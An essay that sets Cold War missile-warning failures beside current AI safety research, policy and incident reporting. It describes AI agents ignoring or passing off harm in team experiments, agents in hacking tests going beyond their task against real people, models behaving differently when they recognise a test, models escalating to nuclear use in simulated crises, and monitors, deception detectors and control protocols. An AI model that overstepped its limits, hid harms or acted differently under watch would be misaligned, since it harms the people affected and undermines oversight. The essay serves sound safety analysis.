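On June 3, 1980, SAC kept its crews on alert for 18 minutes after NORAD rejected the warning. Each command post was responsible for part of the response, and their separate judgments did not quickly produce a decision.

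Teams of AI agents can have a related problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In each team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers who could not talk to one another. The experimenters used five of Anthropic's models and typically repeated each arrangement about 30 times.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were instructed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

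The agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within a $100,000 budget. Discharging all 100 test patients would cost $50,000, and each treatment would add $3,500, so the budget covered only 14 treatments. Since 28 of the patients had sepsis, even a perfect program could treat only half of them within budget.

Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

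Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or to notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the experimenters accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, only four points of that difference remained.

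That is fairly strong evidence for the sepsis task, though a statistical adjustment cannot prove what caused the gap. The experimenters also told the AI model that labeled the agents' behavior how each run had turned out, which could bias its labels. They tried to limit this bias by requiring quotations from the transcripts. These behaviors explained the gap less well in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

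Additional checks, including group chats, reviews by other agents and even reviews that focused on safety, often left the gap in place. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with power to change any part of the system, and to have the manager write a safety specification. NORAD had made a similar change after its false alarms by requiring its commander to release every outgoing warning.

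The comparison is limited because the command posts were meant to check one another, whereas the programmers in the basic team had no such duty. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD and questioned what they saw, and their orders required precautions even when a warning was doubtful. The AI agents mostly kept to their assigned modules, which is often sensible because an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission can also do harm.

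Srinivasan and colleagues cite studies of bystanders in emergencies and of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, but not the missile-warning inquiries. They seem to have drawn the point from social psychology and their own earlier experiments.

### Tests that may not predict real use

Parnas's objection that nobody could rehearse a nuclear attack applies less to AI developers, who can run the same model thousands of times, release it gradually and correct it after seeing how people use it. But they still have to rely on earlier tests to judge how it will behave in new uses.

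In the experiments with teams, Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task but the smallest, three points, on the news task. A developer who had tested only single agents would have missed both gaps, and one who had tested only the news team would have underestimated the gap on the sepsis task.

Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. When UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of AI agents, it gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It had resumed most testing by October.

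NORAD had the reverse problem in November 1979 and remedied it with a separate test center. But an AI test completely cut off from the world may reveal less about how an agent will behave there. AISI drew its lessons from its own incident and several similar ones at other organizations.

NORAD's computers processed test data as real because they could not tell the two apart. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that language models can sometimes distinguish test transcripts from ordinary use. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could therefore pass and still cause harm afterward, a concern with no counterpart in the older record.

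### The 2026 crisis simulations

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. They moved at the same time and were free to bluff. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one without telling the other side.

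At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The table covers each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of its game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached at least a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

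The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulated accidents made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved concession or surrender.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900 with a deadline, on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games might have concluded that the model was safely restrained.

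Payne suspects that training to please human raters had given GPT-5.2 a tendency to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could override it. He acknowledges that he cannot establish this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

The simulations are stronger evidence that a model's behavior can shift sharply with the situation than that a real AI adviser would recommend nuclear strikes 95 percent of the time. Payne had no human players for comparison, although he cites an earlier study in which models were more aggressive than national security experts. His games also had winners and losers, and in some scenarios the leader was told that the opportunity might not return. Wiener's warning about war games applies here because a model playing to win may escalate in ways its users would never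 want in reality.

Payne took the idea of an escalation ladder from Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, and tested Cold War theories about threats and misperception. These ideas come from a different part of the record than the engineers' reports and false-alarm inquiries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which cites Payne, extends such tests to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

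### Singer's objection

P. W. Singer, a political scientist who writes about military technology, thinks these simulations distract from more likely dangers. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. An enemy might fool the machine with false data, and there are no records of nuclear wars to train it on. Above all, he thinks political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to give up the most important decision of their lives. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

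Singer worries more about AI's effect on people's decisions. Countries that fear falling permanently behind may race one another and feel less secure. AI may deceive leaders or make them overconfident. It also helps guide maneuvering hypersonic missiles, which in his view could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. He would rather limit such weapons than pursue what he considers symbolic measures to keep AI away from nuclear launches.

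Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. He defends the simulations as a way to learn how models reason, since governments are already exploring AI for analysis and advice. The two mainly disagree about priorities, and Singer does not show that spending on simulations has reduced funding for work on the dangers he considers more serious.

Perimeter is a problem for Singer's argument about self-confident leaders, because Soviet leaders wanted it out of fear that they would die before they could give an order, not because they doubted their own judgment. Perimeter was also secret, so it is only slightly reassuring that published Chinese requests include no nuclear projects. Submarines had already made very short warning times a problem during the Cold War, before hypersonic missiles.

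### Pledges of human control

In late 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress's defense act for fiscal year 2025 has a similar provision for American forces, which calls for keeping a human in the loop. Singer thinks the two presidents agreed easily because neither would have considered anything else.

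The status of the 2024 agreement is unclear. Getto wrote in May 2026 that the Trump administration had rolled it back, but Singer listed it among existing agreements a few weeks later. It was a statement by two leaders rather than a treaty, so it had no formal procedure for withdrawal.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

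Getto wants binding rules that go further. They would keep AI out of nuclear command entirely and require any military AI system to explain a recommendation in terms a commander can understand before he acts on it. Explanations could help a commander who has time to read them, as DARPA had hoped the explanations from expert systems would.

A promise that a human will make the final decision would leave most of the Cold War dangers in place, because the systems of that period already involved people, including Petrov, the officers at NORAD and the crew in Perimeter's bunker. A president who launched missiles because of a false warning would still have kept the promise. Other countries would also struggle to check whether a government was keeping it, as the secrecy around Perimeter suggests.

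## Concerns that current alignment work seldom takes up

Any claim that AI researchers neglect a concern is provisional, because thousands of papers on AI safety appear every year and one good example can refute the claim. Researchers may also know of concerns they do not cite, and a concern that is rare in technical papers on alignment may be common in law or safety engineering. Eight concerns from the Cold War record are listed below in rough order, starting with the most neglected.

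| Concern | Technical alignment research | Policy and safety engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Training, boredom and checklists for supervisors | Neglected | Partly taken up |
| Separating those who assess a threat from those who respond | Neglected | Partly taken up |
| Requiring a second, independent source before acting | Partly taken up | Partly taken up |
| Counting false alarms and near misses, and publishing the counts | Partly taken up | Partly taken up |
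| One side's precautions setting off the other's | Partly taken up | Partly taken up |
| Divided management and procurement | Neglected | Taken up |
| Deciding not to automate | Partly taken up | Taken up |
| Keeping test data out of live operation | Taken up | Taken up |

### The people who supervise

Bainbridge warned that people are bad at watching for rare faults, and Hawley warned that the Army had put poorly prepared crews in charge of Patriot. Hart and Goldwater thought officers would need procedures worked out in advance if a real attack came. But they asked whether a checklist could cover every scenario, and whether training taught officers when to follow it and when to use their own judgment.

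When alignment researchers run experiments with human supervisors, the supervisors are usually attentive. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. By contrast, if someone who supervises AI agents all day approves 200 actions a day and one in 50,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about once every 250 working days. An experiment that lasts a few hours cannot show whether she would notice it.

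Lawmakers have given supervisors more attention. The human oversight provisions of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mention automation bias by name and call for supervisors of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Kahn points out that an international declaration on military AI and a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons also mention it. She thinks armed forces could manage AI better than companies do, because they control their users through doctrine, testing and rigorous training. Patriot is a reason for caution, since the Army had all these powers and used them to teach crews to trust the software.

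Rules on training supervisors do little about boredom, because a supervisor who understands automation bias can still stop paying attention. Developers' reasonable answer is to have AI monitors watch and send people only the suspicious cases. Monitors do not get bored, but people would then spend their time on alarms, most of them probably false.

### Independent evidence and independent judges

NORAD's rule of dual phenomenology required that two kinds of sensor detect an attack. The nearest equivalent in technical work is AI control, research that tries to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their users. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues proposed having a weaker but more trusted model check a stronger one's work and pass the most suspicious items to a limited number of human reviewers. The weaker model's check is partly independent, but both models learned from similar text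 and may share blind spots.

A record that the agent cannot alter is a closer match to a radar. If an agent reports that it has backed up a hospital's database, its supervisor can ask the storage company whether the copy exists. But many tasks have no such independent check, such as confirming that a legal memo hasn't left out an awkward precedent. The lesson therefore applies well to an agent's actions but poorly to its advice.

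The AI Act requires a second opinion in one case. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match from a street camera, until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This protects against one careless reviewer, but less against a misleading image, because both reviewers may be looking at the same image.

Hart and Goldwater also wanted one commander to judge whether an attack was under way and another to respond, because both jobs would have to be done under extreme pressure and involved different considerations. Everyone they asked agreed, but they found little or no formal study of the question and called for more. Separation also has a drawback, as when SAC kept its crews on alert after NORAD had rejected the warnings of June 1980.

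In AI control experiments, one protocol often both detects suspicious actions and determines the response. When the monitor's suspicion score passes a threshold, the system automatically blocks the action or sends it for review. This makes sense when the response has minor consequences, such as blocking one line of code, but shutting down a service that hospitals depend on might require a separate decision-maker.

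Policy has made more progress, mostly on testing before release. Government institutes and private groups examine new models, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two companies nearly agreed to do something similar in 2026. Once a model is in use, though, its developer usually judges whether something has gone wrong and decides what to do about it. The developer may lose money by withdrawing the model, so it has a stronger reason to play down a problem than NORAD had to dismiss an alarm.

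### Near misses and incident reports

NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers until June 1980, but Hart and Goldwater published how often its officers had met to discuss possible attacks. AI researchers routinely publish false-alarm rates. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested detectors that look for signs of deception in a language model's internal activity. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of ordinary chats, the detectors caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers.

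A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. If one answer in 100,000 is deceptive, a million answers contain about ten deceptive ones, and a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers also flags about 10,000 of those. Reviewers would find about one real case per thousand alarms. Outsiders would need counts from real use to learn how reviewers cope with this, including how many alarms they dismissed and how many dismissals were wrong.

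California has come close to requiring such counts. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

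- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or copies them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
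- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can include a near miss. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added a requirement of death or injury to the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The June 3 alarm at NORAD came from a broken chip. Even if an AI system had caused it, the alarm would not have qualified under these standards, because it hurt nobody and involved no deception.

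*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. That September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). By November the state had announced its next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws that cover incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

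California will publish little of what it learns from incident reports. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must produce a yearly summary that leaves out names, so the public will not find out which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out.

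Incident reports can be useful even when they are anonymous. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a confidential NASA system since 1976, partly because it removes their names before anyone else can read the reports. Leaving out the number of tasks the models carried out is a bigger problem, because readers can learn little from a list of five incidents without knowing that number and how hard anyone looked for trouble.

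The EU's AI Act has a similar gap because it defines a serious incident by the harm it has led to, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Both the AI Act and SB 53 also leave out much of what the Cold War programs covered. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, and SB 53 does not count risks from lawful federal activity as catastrophic.

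Volunteers partly fill the gap through the AI Incident Database, which accepts reports of events that nearly caused harm. The database depends heavily on press coverage, so it misses most of what happens inside companies.

Near-miss counts may also be less useful for systems that learn. NORAD ran the same computers for years, so one year's faults were a fair guide to the next year's. A company that replaces its model every few months may have old counts that describe a system it no longer uses. This is a good reason to publish counts quickly and by model. California's anonymous summary will appear only once a year and will not separate counts by model.

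### Alerts that set off other alerts

Borning feared that in a crisis each superpower would react to the other's precautions. The danger depends on how strongly each side responds. If each response is half as large as the step before it, the exchange dies out. If each is 20 percent larger, the tenth response is about six times the size of the first alert. A quick explanation can stop the escalation by giving the other side a reason not to respond.

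Some technical researchers have taken up the problem. Payne included unannounced accidents in his simulated crises. In 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues surveyed the risks from many AI systems acting together, including feedback loops like those in automated financial trading. But most alignment papers still study one developer's model and the people who use it.

Governments have begun to set up a way to explain incidents to each other. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Within a week the two countries agreed to hold regular talks and create an incident channel. The White House called these "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called them "AI-related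 incidents".

The agreement left out most of the working details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to qualify or what each side would tell the other. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

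A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a more exact model. It required each country to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The wording did not clearly cover the false attack warning of November 1979, which came from test data inside NORAD's own computers, but Brezhnev thought the incident dangerous enough to write to Carter about it.

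*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, under which countries would share information about their use of military systems that learn from data. It would build on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies began using in 1972 to prevent collisions and misunderstandings. A navy can see the other side's ship but may not be able to tell whether a person or a program steered it, so the other side's explanation of an incident would be harder to check than it was in 1972.

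### Divided management and hazard analysis

Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for missile warning. SAC ran the sensors, the Communications Command ran the communications and electronics, the Systems Command developed new equipment, and the Aerospace Defense Command kept the command post and interpreted the data. Over the previous ten years, the Air Force had been cutting its bomber defenses and had come under pressure, much of it from Congress, to shrink the Aerospace Defense Command's headquarters. It split up the warning mission as part of that effort, even as the mission grew. The senators did not think the split had caused the June alarms, but they wanted one commander to manage the money and equipment.

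Organizations often divide responsibility for AI products too. One company may train the model, another build an agent from it, and a hospital use the agent. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by giving the original maker's duties to any company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. Technical researchers mostly leave such questions to lawyers and managers, which is reasonable because no change to a model can settle who is responsible for it. Srinivasan and colleagues came close to the subject when they put one agent in charge of a team's safety, but their organization consisted entirely of AI agents.

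The lesson about procurement has partly reversed, because buying too quickly may now be a risk as well as buying too slowly. The Air Force conceived NORAD's computer system in 1968 but did not bring it into service until 1979. After the false alarms, officials approved the separate test center in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, so the process could move quickly when senior people cared. Slow purchasing of AI models today would leave an armed force with outdated ones, while fast updates could change a system before its operators had learned how the last version failed.

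Safety engineers have methods for examining the organization and the machine together. Nancy Leveson, who worked with Knight on the failures of separately written programs, later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst lists the losses to prevent, diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, and asks how each command could be unsafe. The table applies the usual questions to SAC's order to alert its bomber crews and to an order to stop an AI agent.

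| How the order could be unsafe | Alerting the bomber crews | Stopping an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | An officer who has seen many false alarms ignores a real attack | A monitor misses an agent that is deleting backups |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | False numbers send crews to their aircraft in a crisis, which alarms the Soviet Union | The agent stops halfway through moving patient records |
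| It comes too late | The first missiles have already landed | Confidential data have already left the building |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | SAC stays on alert after NORAD has rejected the warning | Staff restart the agent before they find the cause |

In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for monitoring an AI agent and found that STPA could identify causes of failure that less structured methods might miss. The plan was a sketch of a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that AI developers prepare such cases. A developer might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would keep the model from causing one, or that the model is trustworthy.

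Safety cases would have forced NORAD's managers to write down why test data could not reach the live system. But people can write them badly. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, an official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

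Researchers have also applied the theory of normal accidents, Sagan's starting point, directly to AI. Matthijs Maas did so in a 2018 paper on regulating AI, and in 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues argued that AI systems have the complexity and close connections that make such accidents likely. However, Maas and Bianchi's group were working on policy and accidents rather than on how to train an aligned model.

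### Deciding not to automate

In the 1980s Ornstein, Smith and Suchman opposed giving computers decisions in which a mistake could be devastating, and Brooks thought the commander's mind should be the last thing to replace. Policymakers still withhold some decisions from computers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the example of the B-21 bomber, which the United States decided not to fly without a crew on nuclear missions. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, explained that he liked "the man in the loop" for that work. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as using only a personality profile to predict that a person will commit a crime.

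Technical researchers are more divided. Most work on oversight and corrigibility starts with a system that acts and looks for ways to make it safer. In 2025, however, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. People would still decide whether to act, but this safeguard could fail if someone connected the system's predictions to a program that acted on them.

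### Test data in live systems

NORAD let test data reach live displays three times in four months. Software companies now normally keep test and live systems on separate computers, a practice so ordinary that few researchers would write a paper about it. AI agents have made the separation harder again, as UK AISI's experience with hacking tests shows.

With a system that learns, test material can also cause trouble without reaching a live display. If exam questions get into a model's training data, its score on that exam will be too high. Researchers therefore often put a unique string of characters in their test files so that developers can find the files and remove them. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of its Claude Opus 4 model had trained on published transcripts from an experiment about a deceptive AI, and that it sometimes behaved like the AI in them.

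Keeping tests separate from real operations conflicts with one remedy for bored supervisors. Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, and the screener learns afterward that it was a test. An AI company could similarly plant harmful actions among the ones its reviewers see and measure how many they catch. It would have to make sure that nobody later in the process mistook the planted actions for real ones.
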